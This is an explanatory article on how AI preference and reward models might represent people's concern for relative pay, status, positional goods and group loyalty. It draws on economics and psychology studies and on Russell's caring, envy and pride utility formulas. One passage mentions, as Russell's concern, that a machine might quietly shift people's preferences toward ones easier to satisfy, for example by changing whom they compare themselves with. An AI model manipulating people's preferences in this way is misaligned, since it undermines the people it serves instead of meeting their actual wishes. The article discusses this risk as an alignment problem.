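# How AI systems should model group identity and relative social standing in human preferences

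## What is a preference about one's group or one's rank?

People want income, health and comfort for themselves, but they also care how they compare with others and how their groups are doing. Economists and psychologists have written about these comparative and group-based preferences since at least the nineteenth century. These preferences now also matter to people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because many such systems recommend, decide or write based on a model of what people prefer, and that model can leave out rank and group membership.

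A choice between two jobs shows what a model misses when it ignores other people's pay. One job pays 90 (in thousands a year) at a firm where colleagues earn 70. The other pays 100 at a firm where colleagues earn 130. The work, hours and town are the same. Suppose Ana is offered both jobs and takes the first. A model that considers only her own pay, and assumes that people prefer more pay to less, can predict only the second, however steeply it has satisfaction rise with pay. Once the model's builders learn what Ana chose, they can treat her choice as a mistake. Or they can drop the assumption and conclude that she likes small salaries, in which case the model will soon recommend her a job that pays 60. Both conclusions may be wrong, since the model leaves out her colleagues' pay, which would explain her choice.

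### Preferences and the models that predict them

A person who prefers one option to another would choose it, or judge it better, if both were available. A utility function represents a person's preferences by giving each outcome a number, with larger numbers for preferred outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. One of these conditions, transitivity, is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

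This framework allows preferences about more than one's own pay. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes human objectives as preferences among "lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a complete future includes what happens to everyone. That includes Ana's colleagues and their salaries, so her choice is consistent. The problem arises when a modeller, for convenience, writes utility as u(own pay) where u(own pay, colleagues' pay) is needed. The second function can give colleagues' pay enough weight to rank the first job higher.

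A preference model is any model that predicts which of several options a person would choose or rate higher, such as an economist's equation for job choice or the software that suggests films. A reward model is a preference model that developers use to train an AI system. People compare two AI answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers like the preferred ones. The developers then adjust the AI system until its answers score well. As a result, an error in a reward model can affect how the AI system behaves, while an error in an ordinary preference model only produces a bad forecast.

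A social preference is one that depends on what other people receive as well as on what one receives. The term covers motives that have little in common.

| Term | Meaning | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Envy term | The part of a utility function that falls when others are ahead | What she would lose at the second firm from earning 30 less than her colleagues |
| Pride term | The part that rises when one is ahead | What she gains at the first firm from earning 20 more |
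| Inequity aversion | A dislike of unequal outcomes, including those in one's own favour | Unease at both firms, and more of it at the second, where the gap is 30 instead of 20 |
| External preference | A preference about what other people should get, as opposed to what one gets oneself | A wish that the cleaners at the second firm earned more, whether or not she ever works there |

Ana might choose the first job out of envy, pride or inequity aversion, even though enjoying being ahead and disliking inequality are nearly opposite preferences. A third offer of 90 at a firm where everyone earns 90 would distinguish these two, because she would take it if she were averse to inequity and keep the first job if she were proud.

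### Four concerns that resemble each other

Relative standing is a person's position compared with others, in income, rank, respect or any other dimension they value. It always depends on a reference group, the people with whom someone compares themselves. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen wrote of those "with whom he is accustomed to class himself". The reference group can determine which option gives a person higher standing. If Ana hardly thinks about her colleagues and compares herself with neighbours who earn 95, the second job puts her ahead of them and the first leaves her behind. She should then take the second job because of the same concern for relative standing that seemed to favour the first.

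A person can care about the welfare of their group without caring about its rank. In psychology, an ingroup is a group a person considers themselves part of, and an outgroup is one they don't. A retired nurse who votes for better pay for nurses gains no money from it and may not be comparing nurses with anyone. She wants nurses to do well, which doesn't require another profession to do badly.

People also have preferences about what kind of person to be, or about doing what people like them do. These are called identity preferences. For example, a trade unionist may refuse to cross a picket line even when one more worker inside would make no difference to the strike. The refusal need not change anyone's income or rank, so a model could record everything each party receives and still fail to represent the preference behind it.

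The wish for respect as an equal is the easiest to mistake for a wish for rank, since people with either wish resent being looked down on. Veblen separated the two. He wrote that a person needs about as much as others in their class for peace of mind, and that it is "extremely gratifying" to have something more. Everyone in a community can have as much as the others, but they can't all have more.

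Survey evidence often doesn't separate a desire for respect from a desire for higher rank. In their review *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) rely partly on a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, in which those who felt respected reported higher well-being. Respondents were asked whether they felt that others treated them with respect, and whether they felt proud of something. Someone whom everyone treats as an equal, but not as a superior, would say yes to the first question. The finding is therefore good evidence that people need respect, but weaker evidence that they need to rank above others.

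### Status: how people get it and why they want it

Anderson and colleagues define status, also called prestige, as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person because they think that person has qualities useful to them. Dominance is rank gained through intimidation and coercion. Power is control over resources or the capacity to punish. People defer to a powerful colleague because they must, not necessarily out of respect. For example, a supervisor who owes the post to a relative may have plenty of power and no prestige. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) describe social rank as "granted as well as grabbed", and most hierarchies contain some of each.

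Status also varies with the setting. The same person can have high status at work and little at home, and income brings status only where others take it as a sign of something they value. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1954 study of a university research group in which status depended on technical skill and not on income. Money also doesn't impress people who have just as much of it. So Ana, who earns 90 among colleagues who earn 70, ranks higher in pay, but her pay gives her higher status only if those colleagues see it as a mark of competence.

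Ana may want that status for itself or for what it brings. The best-paid person in an office might be first in line for promotion, for example, or have more say in decisions. Both motives lead to the same choice as long as those benefits come with the rank, but they can lead to different choices when she can get the benefits without it. If the second firm guaranteed her the same promotions and the same say, she would switch and take the extra 10 if she wanted rank only for its benefits, but she might stay if she wanted it for itself.

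The Berkeley review counts a motive as fundamental only if it does not derive from another one. The main alternative it considers is that people seek status merely to be liked, out of a need to belong. The review reports that self-rated status still predicted well-being after researchers controlled for how accepted and liked people felt, which is evidence against that explanation. But people might still pursue status to get power and resources, an older view that *Status as a Valued Resource* (Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, 2004) examined using a two-stage game in which participants tried to win a risky, all-or-nothing prize. From the way participants played, Huberman and colleagues concluded that people value status as a resource in itself. A laboratory game can establish that such a motive exists, but it can hardly show how much that motive contributes to a decision like Ana's, where pay,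 security and esteem arrive together.

### Positional goods

Veblen argued that once a community produces more than bare subsistence, people seek wealth for the honour it confers. They make "invidious comparisons", his neutral term for rating people by their worth. He thought each gain soon stops pleasing, so the person seeks a wider lead over the average. He concluded that industry might eventually satisfy a desire for comfort alone, but that no general increase in wealth can come close to satisfying people's desire to excel one another. He accepted that comfort, security and power are also motives, but considered emulation the main one. His chapter relies on conjecture about early societies and contains no measurements, so it is better treated as a hypothesis about what drives people than as a finding.

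The British economist Fred Hirsch gave the idea its modern name, the positional good, which is a good whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), he gives social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership as examples, and argues that growth cannot satisfy the demand for them. He contrasts the positional economy with a material economy, whose output can rise indefinitely as productivity improves. The Harvard Crimson's review of the book, *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), compares the result to a crowd at the circus, where one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everybody is on tiptoe.

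According to Schneider (2007), in *The Nature, History and Significance of the Concept of Positional Goods*, Hirsch intended "positional goods" to mean goods that please some owners by raising their status, a satisfaction only a minority can have, but R. C. O. Matthews, Robert Frank and Ugo Pagano each later redefined the term to suit their own arguments. Hirsch's wording was broad enough to allow this, because it covered anything scarce or liable to crowding. A quiet beach, for example, loses value when others arrive, even if its visitors don't care about status.

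There is also disagreement about how much of life is positional. Hirsch counted good jobs among positional goods. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, objects that this holds only near the top. There can be only 500 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, and high barriers to entry make medicine effectively positional, but the number of companies has no fixed limit and employers in many skilled trades are always looking for more people. Education is also partly positional. Hirsch's son Donald, in an essay in the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, grants that a better-educated workforce can make everyone richer, but adds that employers also use qualifications to filter applicants, past the point where this helps much to identify who could do the job. A degree therefore provides useful knowledge and also moves its holder up the queue for jobs. Ana's salary is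 partly positional too, since it pays the rent whatever her colleagues earn but also ranks her against them. It makes sense for a modeller to ask how positional each good is, and to expect the answer to vary.

### Groups and social identity

Veblen supposed that people compared groups before they compared individuals within a group, and that the holder of a war trophy at first saw himself as the keeper of his group's honour. The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner built a theory around group comparison in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979). In their account, people sort themselves and others into social categories, such as nations, professions or speakers of a language. They identify with a category when they make it part of their self-image, and the part of the self-image that comes from such memberships is their social identity. Because people want to think well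 of themselves, they want their group to compare well with other groups that seem relevant. If it does not, they try to leave it or raise its standing. How far any of this guides behaviour depends on salience, which is how strongly a situation brings a particular membership to mind. Old friends at dinner treat each other almost wholly as individuals, while soldiers fighting an opposing army treat the enemy almost wholly as members of that army.

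The theory grew out of experiments in which researchers divided people into groups at random, on the pretext of a trivial test. Each person then shared out money between two anonymous others, identified only by a code number and a group. Participants could not award money to themselves. They favoured their own group, though fairness also influenced them. When increasing their group's total conflicted with increasing its lead over the other group, they cared more about the lead. In an invented example, such a person would choose 9 for the ingroup and 5 for the outgroup over 12 for each. Tajfel and Turner described the money as a dimension of comparison, the only one available.

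Critics objected that participants were doing what they thought the experimenters expected. Tajfel and Turner answered that few participants had guessed the hypothesis, that those few did not always conform to it, and that the objection does not explain why rivalry is so much easier to prompt than cooperation. Whether or not the critics are right, "caring about one's group" can mean wanting the group to have more or wanting it to have more than other groups, and a model needs to distinguish the two. The second is a preference about relative standing, applied to a group instead of a person.

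### Why alignment researchers raise the matter

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates his proposal for alignment, which has three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible; it starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. A machine that serves one person can learn that person's wish for rank like any other preference, but a machine that serves several people must also decide whose preferences to satisfy when they conflict, a problem that economists and philosophers call social aggregation. Russell lists three open problems in aggregation: the preferences of evil individuals, the comparison of one person's preferences with another's, and "relative preferences and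 positional goods", for which he cites Veblen and Hirsch. He doesn't propose a solution to the last of these, and some critics go further, objecting that alignment methods treat preferences as asocial from the start.

Ana's first job shows why the item is on the list. An assistant working only for her could rightly recommend it, but one working for the whole office would have to consider that her lead puts each of her colleagues 20 behind her. If they care about standing as she does, they lose something when she arrives, and no set of salaries can put everyone ahead.

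Russell raises a further difficulty in the same paper, which he calls the plasticity of preferences. People seem to acquire many of their preferences by adopting ones that would explain the behaviour of those around them, so a person's group supplies some of the preferences that a machine then tries to learn. The machine might also gradually change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. This is unusually easy with preferences about rank, because a system that cannot raise Ana's pay can still influence whom she compares herself with.

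## How much do rank and group membership change what people choose?

Ana is an invented case, but Sara Solnick and David Hemenway put nearly the same choice to 257 staff, faculty members and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. Each respondent picked one of two imaginary societies with identical prices. In the first, the respondent would earn, say, 50,000 dollars a year and everyone else 25,000. In the second, the respondent would earn 100,000 and everyone else 200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, 48 percent chose the first society, where they would have less money but be ahead of others.

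There are reasons to doubt that so many people would really give up half their income for rank. The respondents only had to tick a box, and they gave up nothing by doing so. They also came from one school of public health, so they do not represent any wider population. Some of them may not have believed the assurance about prices, since in a real city neighbours who earn twice as much also bid up the rents. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects this kind of evidence altogether and argues that people's actual choices show an interest in real income, not relative income. To answer that objection, researchers need cases in which people's circumstances really change, or in which people have to give something up to get what they choose.

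### Neighbours' earnings

Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched American survey respondents to average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more reported less happiness. A rise in neighbours' earnings went with roughly the same loss of happiness as an equally large cut in a person's own income, which implies that an equal rise for everyone in an area would hardly change happiness there. Respondents were interviewed twice, so Luttmer could check whether a person's happiness fell as local earnings rose. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises only because unhappy people tend to live in rich areas.

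It is harder to explain why having richer neighbours is associated with lower happiness. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) separates four ways in which other people's income can affect someone: through public goods such as parks, through the cost of living, through people's expectations of their own future income, and through direct feelings about others having more. Only the last is a social preference. The paper also complicates Luttmer's result, since higher incomes nearby were associated with greater well-being, and only higher incomes across the wider region were associated with less.

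Most Americans may not compare themselves with their neighbours. In *Where the streets have no name*, researchers asked people in the United States what they thought others earned. Those who gave higher estimates of their neighbours' income were happier overall, though less satisfied with their own income. But higher incomes among people of a respondent's own age consistently went with lower well-being.

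A lottery comes closer to an experiment, because chance decides who gets richer. Kuhn and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and their Neighbors*, studied a Dutch lottery that draws a postcode each week and pays the ticket holders who live there. People next door to winners reported being no less happy than others, but they owned more cars, so their neighbours' luck seems to have affected what they bought without affecting how they said they felt. Training a preference model on happiness ratings would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about whether neighbours' winnings matter from training it on purchases.

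### When colleagues' pay becomes visible

The most careful test of Ana's situation comes from the University of California. In 2008 the newspaper *The Sacramento Bee* put the salaries of all California state employees on a searchable website. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of employees at three campuses to tell them about the site. Some days later they asked all employees at those campuses how satisfied they were with their pay and their job, whether they thought their pay was fair, and how likely they were to look for another job. The main sample contains 6,411 people whose answers the researchers could match to payroll records.

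The email raised the share of people who had used the website from 19 percent to almost half. At the Los Angeles campus, where the survey asked what people had looked up, 87 percent of those who used the site because of the email had checked the pay of colleagues in their own department. Card and colleagues therefore compared each person with the median earner in the same department, treating faculty and other staff separately.

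Among people who earned less than that median, satisfaction fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. The share who were both dissatisfied and very likely to look rose by 5.2 points, or about two fifths. Most of this came from the lowest-paid quarter of each department. People above the median showed no detectable change.

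These averages include everyone who got the email, and many of them never opened the site. If the whole effect came from the 28 percent who visited because of the email, the effect on them would be about 3.6 times as large, or about 15 percentage points for job search. Card and colleagues regard the larger number as an upper bound for employees in general, since people who care a lot about relative pay are probably the ones who visit.

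People might also react to colleagues' salaries without caring about rank. Learning that a colleague in the same job earns more may lead them to expect a pay rise themselves. Economists call this rational updating, and it predicts that the news will make people more satisfied with their jobs, the opposite of what a concern for relative standing predicts.

| | People paid below the median | People paid above the median |
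|---|---|---|
| If people care about relative pay | Less satisfied | More satisfied, perhaps only slightly |
| If people only update their prospects | More satisfied | Less satisfied |
| What the researchers found | Less satisfied | No detectable change |

The findings favour relative pay, but they don't rule out the other account. As Card and colleagues concede, a low-paid employee could end up with better long-run prospects and still be less satisfied today and more willing to leave, for instance because getting a rise now requires an unpleasant negotiation. In *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2022) describe an experiment that helps show both motives. They gave some of 2,060 employees of a large company accurate information about other people's salaries. Employees who learned that their peers earned more than they had thought worked less hard, while those who learned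 this about their managers worked harder. Employees may hope to earn a manager's salary later, whereas they compare a peer's salary with what they earn now.

The researchers may also have produced the discontent themselves by writing to people about "pay inequality". Card and colleagues tested this by sending some employees in Los Angeles a second version of the email. The wording was almost the same, but it pointed to a list of top administrators' salaries, which gave no information about the employees' own colleagues. Low-paid employees who received it showed no significant change. So the discontent came from learning colleagues' actual salaries, not just from reading about inequality.

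The study's main weakness is that only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and the email made people slightly less likely to answer. The email about administrators lowered the response rate by a similar amount, which suggests that people disliked getting two emails rather than what the first one was about. The answers are also self-reports, so the researchers checked the campus directories two to three years later to see who had left. People who had said they were very likely to look for another job were 19.5 percentage points more likely to have left. The original email's effect on departures was far less certain. The estimated increase was 2.3 points among the lowest-paid quarter, just short of statistical significance. By then many other employees had probably found the website, and a recession had made it hard to change jobs.

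A similar but unplanned experiment took place across Norway in 2001, when newspapers put tax records online and anyone could look up a neighbour's income in seconds. The records were already public, but few people had consulted them before then. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and compared, among other things, people with better and worse internet access. He found that putting the records online widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29 percent and the life satisfaction gap by 21 percent.

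A gap can widen because poorer people feel worse, because richer people feel better, or both, so these two figures cannot confirm the one-sided pattern from California. After the Norwegian change, a man with a low income could see what his neighbours earned, but they could also see what he earned and begin to treat him accordingly. Some of the lost happiness may therefore come from lost respect rather than private comparison. The Norwegian evidence also doesn't come from a randomised experiment, although the many years of surveys before 2001 make coincidence a less likely explanation.

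### What people pay for a visible rank

Unlike these studies, *Status Goods* (Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, 2017) observed people spending money on rank, with the help of a large Indonesian bank. The bank's platinum credit card requires an income of about $35,500 a year. The bank's median customer earns $4,260, and only a tenth of its card customers qualify. The card is dark purple with "Platinum" in large letters across the front. It also brings a higher credit limit, airport lounge access and discounts, so customers may want it for those benefits rather than for status.

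To separate demand for the platinum card from demand for its benefits, the researchers had a bank offer 835 customers a paid upgrade. One group could buy the platinum card, and the other could buy the same benefits on a plain card. The bank told both groups that it had picked them at random, so that they wouldn't take the offer as a compliment. At the same price, 21.0 percent accepted the platinum card and 13.7 percent accepted the benefits alone, so about a third of the demand for the platinum card came from the card itself. When the bank called back those who had refused the plain version and offered 25 percent off the price, acceptance rose by only 3.7 points.

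The experiment shows that relative standing influences people's real choices, at least among prosperous customers in Indonesian cities. That influence was limited, since nearly four in five customers turned the platinum card down. The experiment can't establish whether buyers valued the rank for itself or for benefits such as better service from a waiter.

Records of card use suggest that being seen with a platinum card is a large part of its appeal. Platinum holders were more likely than similar customers to use their card in bars and restaurants, although a survey found that they did not eat out more. When they paid for a restaurant meal with it, 48 percent were passing up a discount or cash-back offer on another card in their wallet.

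Bursztyn and colleagues also tested whether the card is a positional good. The bank offered platinum holders a more expensive "diamond" card with no additional benefits. Some of them also learned, truthfully, that the bank had recently lowered the income requirement for platinum, which made their current card less exclusive but left its benefits unchanged. Of those who learned this, 41 percent accepted the offer, compared with 22 percent of the others. The sample had only 93 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 19 percentage points.

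### Does last place hurt more than other places?

In California the lowest-paid quarter of each department reacted most, which may mean that people mainly want to avoid the bottom. Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues proposed this in *Last-Place Aversion* (2014). In their laboratory experiments, participants randomly placed last took gambles that could lift them out of last place, while people in other places rejected the same gambles. In a giving game, participants ranked second to last were the most likely to give money to the person just above them instead of the person just below. A gift to the person below might have let that person overtake them.

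Kuziemko and colleagues thought that an aversion to being in last place could explain why some low-paid workers oppose raising the minimum wage. In survey data they report, people who earned just above the minimum wage were the most likely to oppose an increase, which would let those below them catch up. But these workers have other reasons for concern, including the fear that their employer will cut hours or jobs, and we can't tell from a survey answer which reason they had.

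The laboratory result has not replicated well. Camerer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated a set of published experiments and counted a result as replicated if it was statistically significant and in the same direction. The result from Kuziemko and colleagues failed that test. Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2025), in *Last word not yet spoken*, also repeated the experiment and found no aversion to last place. When they changed the design so that participants kept the same rank from one round to the next, last place bothered people distinctly more than the other places did, and people at most ranks disliked changes that reversed the order.

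People may mind their rank only once it has lasted a while. Laboratory rankings can change every few minutes, while positions in an office or a neighbourhood last for years. If so, laboratory results are a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere, but this explanation was found after the fact and should be tested on a fresh sample. For now, a general dislike of being overtaken seems a safer assumption for a model than a special dread of being last.

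### Dividing money between groups

Rank among individuals is half the subject. The experiments behind social identity theory, in which people shared out money between members of randomly formed groups, used tables of payments that put a price on wanting one's group to be ahead. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour*, ran them with schoolboys of 14 and 15 in Bristol, and in one experiment the pretext for the grouping was a taste for the paintings of Klee or Kandinsky. A typical table ran in 13 steps, of which these are five:

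| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for a boy in the ingroup | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Points for a boy in the outgroup | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Lead of the ingroup boy | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Total for both | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |

A boy who wanted his own group to have as much as possible would choose 19 points for the ingroup boy and 25 for the outgroup boy, which also gives the two boys the highest total. A boy who wanted his group to be as far ahead as possible would choose 7 and 1, and the ingroup boy would get 12 fewer points. For each extra point of lead, the ingroup boy loses one point and the outgroup boy loses two.

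Choices from one table cannot show whether the boys wanted to be ahead, were careless or liked small numbers, so the researchers also gave them the same table with the groups exchanged. In that version, choosing 25 for the ingroup and 19 for the outgroup gives the ingroup the most points and the largest lead, and also produces the largest total. If the boys had cared only about points, they would have chosen the same end of both tables. They did not, because they also wanted a lead, which moved their choices in the first table away from the end with the most points.

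The samples were small and came from one city, and the points were worth fractions of a penny. No boy could pay himself, so favouring his own group cost him nothing. Anyone modelling job choices, donations or votes also needs to know whether people favour their group when it leaves them worse off.

### Loyalty or expected return?

*Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled 212 results from experiments in which people had to give something up to help others. On average, people were more cooperative towards members of their own group by 0.32 standard deviations, which psychologists call a small to medium effect. At that size, a random decision about an ingroup member is more generous than a random decision about an outgroup member about 59 times in 100, where 50 would mean no favouritism. Many of the studies also included strangers whose group was unknown. People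 favoured their own group over these strangers more than they favoured the strangers over the other group. In this respect, people seem to show less rivalry when they have to give something up to help than they did with the Bristol tables.

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi thought that people favour members of their own group because they expect members to help each other and want to keep a good reputation within the group, and that loyalty matters little. His account predicts favouritism only where the person helping can benefit in return. Balliet and colleagues compared the dictator games in their collection, in which one person divides money and the other has no say, with the social dilemmas, in which each person's result depends on what both do. Favouritism was 0.42 standard deviations in the social dilemmas and 0.19 in the dictator games. It was also stronger when both people knew that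 they shared a group than when only one of them knew.

Expected return seems to account for about half of the favouritism in social dilemmas. This assumes that expected return is the only difference between social dilemmas and dictator games, but separate teams also ran them with separate participants. The favouritism that remains in dictator games is small, but expected return cannot easily explain it. A system that observes Ana lending money to people from her home town and not to others therefore can't assume that she cares more about them. She may expect them to repay her, in which case she would lend just as readily to an outsider who offered collateral.

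Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, studied nationality, a group membership that matters outside the laboratory. Their 18,411 participants played a game in which each of two people does better by keeping their money, whatever the other does, but both do better if both give than if both keep it. Participants gave more to compatriots than to foreigners, whether their decisions were public or private, and the difference was similar across countries. The result for private decisions counts against the part of Yamagishi's account that concerns reputation, because a gift that no one sees can't improve the giver's reputation. The other part could still hold, since participants may have trusted compatriots to give in return.

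Critics have said since the first studies that participants do what they think the experimenter wants. Large samples don't solve this problem, because a player who is told only a partner's nationality has little else to respond to, whether the study covers one country or 42. Letting people answer in private removes the audience of other players but not the experimenter. The best protection is evidence from decisions that people don't know anyone is studying, which is much of the value of the Indonesian bank's sales offers. No study here tests group membership as cleanly, so the effect sizes from the group experiments deserve more caution than the pay and credit card results, particularly as estimates of what people do in daily life.

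### What a preference model has to represent

To predict choices like these, a model needs a reference group for each person, and the same group won't work for everybody. Card and colleagues tested what happened when they compared people with the whole campus instead of their department. The effects shrank for administrative and other staff, which suggests that they compare themselves with coworkers in their own department. For faculty, the broader comparison worked at least as well, and they may know and care what others in their field earn elsewhere on campus.

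The model also needs to include what the person believes about the reference group, which can be far from the facts. Card and colleagues note that about a third of American companies forbid employees to discuss their pay. An employee at such a company can earn well below the median for years without knowing it or being unhappy about it. When the Californian employees opened the website, the only thing that changed was what they knew about salaries. A system with access to payroll data would therefore overpredict discontent if it used the true figures, and telling employees those figures would produce the discontent it predicted.

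The second requirement is that a model give more weight to being behind than to being ahead. The Californian evidence suggests that Ana would lose something at the second firm from earning 30 less than her colleagues, but gain little at the first from earning 20 more. She should therefore like a job that pays everyone 90, including her, about as much as the job at the first firm. A model that gave equal weight to being ahead and behind would wrongly predict that she would accept lower pay to earn more than her colleagues.

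But the asymmetry varies by setting. *Preferences for rank in competition* found that people in a hypothetical contest minded dropping from first to second more than dropping from second-to-last to last. People in second place were also willing to take risks to win. Faculty in California became more satisfied when they learned that they earned more than the campus median, unlike those who were ahead only in their department. Perhaps people value being at the top when there is a recognised contest to win, and otherwise mostly want to avoid being at the bottom. Whatever the reason, the shape of the curve should depend on the setting.

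A model's predictions also depend on whether it measures position by rank or by distance. When Card and colleagues included both in one analysis, rank predicted how low earners reacted, and the size of the pay gap did not add significantly to the prediction. Suppose four colleagues earn 60, 62, 64 and 90. If the top earner gets a rise to 120, the others each fall 30 further behind, but everyone's rank stays the same. A model based on gaps predicts much more resentment, while one based on rank predicts no increase.

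Salience is the third thing to represent, and it works differently for groups and for pay. The Bristol boys favoured their own group because of a label alone, with no history and no reason to think the other group was worse. The low-paid Californians who were emailed about pay inequality but not shown colleagues' salaries did not react. Mentioning a group can be enough to change what a person chooses, while a pay comparison seems to need numbers. The same person may therefore split a sum evenly on one screen and favour compatriots on another that displays a flag, and the two choices will be inconsistent in a model that includes only the amounts. The economists Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li have measured how far such a label shifts the weight people give another person's payoff, and researchers have since run the same kind of test on language models.

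Finally, people differ a great deal in how much group membership affects their choices. In *Deconstructing bias in social preferences reveals groupy and not-groupy behavior*, Kranton, Pease and colleagues (2020) had about 140 participants divide money between themselves and others in two settings, one with arbitrary groups and one with groups based on political leanings. Some participants treated ingroup and outgroup differently in both settings. Others, whom the paper calls "not groupy", gave the same amount regardless of the recipient's group. They also decided faster, as one would expect if they were ignoring group membership.

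Members of a political party favoured their own side more than independents with the same opinions did. They also showed more favouritism when the groups were arbitrary and unrelated to their party, which attachment to the party would not explain. It seems that people who readily take sides are more likely to join parties in the first place. However, the sample is small, and a stable willingness to do what experimenters seem to expect could produce some of the consistency between political and arbitrary groups.

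If the finding holds, averages such as 0.32 standard deviations describe few people. If participants give 1 dollar more to ingroup members on average, all of them might give 1 dollar more, or a third might give 3 dollars more and the rest nothing extra. A model fitted to the average would be right about everyone in the first case and wrong about everyone in the second. A model could also go wrong by inferring dissatisfaction from job searches. In the Californian data, low-paid men and women were equally dissatisfied after seeing their colleagues' salaries, but the women were more likely to say they were looking for another job, so the model would wrongly rate the men as less dissatisfied.

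One person's concern for rank can vary. Bursztyn and colleagues asked some of 405 online participants to write about an event that had made them proud, and others to write about their use of media. Those who wrote about a proud event were then less keen on vouchers for luxury clothing, relative to ordinary clothing. The same exercise with 167 bank customers also suggested weaker demand for the platinum card, but the sample was too small for a firm estimate. If a few minutes of writing can weaken the wish for a status good, a model should not treat someone's luxury purchases during a bad month as evidence of a fixed trait. Groupiness looks steadier. In the experiment by Kranton and colleagues, how a person treated an arbitrary group carried over to politics, so what a model learns about groupiness in one setting can help in another.

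## How can these concerns be written as a utility function?

A model of Ana's choice needs u(own pay, colleagues' pay) in place of u(own pay), and economists have proposed several versions of that function. They differ on whether a person who is ahead enjoys the lead or feels uneasy about it, and on whether it matters who the other people are. Models of identity also add a nonmonetary term, such as the discomfort of acting out of character.

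### Caring, envy and pride

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, begins with a world of two people, Alice and Bob. Each has an intrinsic well-being, which covers shelter, warmth, safety and whatever else is good for a person without reference to anyone else's life. Call these w_A and w_B. Alice's overall utility, U_A, is her own intrinsic well-being plus a caring factor C times Bob's:

U_A = w_A + C·w_B

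If C is 0.5, Alice will give up one unit of her own well-being whenever Bob gains more than two. If C is zero, she is selfish and takes whatever she can get away with. If C is negative, she prefers Bob to be worse off even when her own well-being stays the same. Russell calls this negative altruism and distinguishes it from greed, since a greedy person takes from others only to have more.

Bob also has a caring factor, which need not equal Alice's. Russell imagines a household robot that maximises the sum of their utilities. If Bob's factor is 0.5 and Alice's is zero, the sum is 1.5·w_A + w_B. The robot gives Alice's well-being 1.5 times as much weight as Bob's because both of them value it. Bob may end up with less than Alice because he is nicer. Russell grants that this looks unfair, but points out that Bob, as the model describes him, would resist a transfer from Alice to himself. His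 resistance is easier to believe if Alice is his newborn daughter. If Bob resented the difference, his utility function would need another term.

Envy and pride supply such terms. In Russell's account, an envious person is unhappier the further the other is ahead, and a proud person is happier the larger their own lead. With E for the strength of Alice's envy and P for the strength of her pride, her utility becomes:

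U_A = w_A + C·w_B − E·(w_B − w_A) + P·(w_A − w_B)

Collecting the terms in w_A and those in w_B gives:

U_A = (1 + E + P)·w_A + (C − E − P)·w_B

The last bracket is the total weight Alice gives to Bob's well-being. Envy and pride reduce it exactly as malice would, so an observer may struggle to tell the three apart by her choices. If E + P is greater than C, anything that harms Bob and leaves Alice's own life unchanged makes her better off, even if she has never wished him harm.

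Russell illustrates the strength of such feelings with a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs. After a flood in Bangladesh, a farmer who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children told Sachs that he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. The formula does not easily produce that answer. If C = 0 and E + P = 0.4, each unit the farmer loses lowers his utility by 1.4, and each unit his neighbour loses raises it by 0.4. The neighbour must therefore lose more than 3.5 times as much for the farmer to be better off than before the flood. If the two men lose equally, the farmer's utility falls by exactly his own loss, however envious he is. His remark makes more sense as consolation than as a report of his overall welfare.

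To apply the formula to Ana's two jobs, let pay stand for well-being, with x for her own pay and y for her colleagues' pay. Suppose she doesn't care about her colleagues' welfare for its own sake, so C = 0, and feels envy and pride equally strongly, so E = P = 0.2.

First job: 90 − 0.2·(70 − 90) + 0.2·(90 − 70) = 90 + 4 + 4 = 98

Second job: 100 − 0.2·(130 − 100) + 0.2·(100 − 130) = 100 − 6 − 6 = 88

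The job with the lower salary has the higher utility. It would for any values of E and P that add up to more than 0.2, so a modeller learns only that E + P is greater than 0.2 from Ana's decision.

The calculation also reveals a fault in the model. The envy term adds 4 to the first job, where Ana has nobody to envy, and the pride term takes 6 from the second, where she isn't ahead of anyone. Both terms are multiples of the same gap, so only the sum of their weights affects the result. The model can't describe a person who hates being behind but doesn't care about being ahead. Card and colleagues found a similar pattern among Californian employees.

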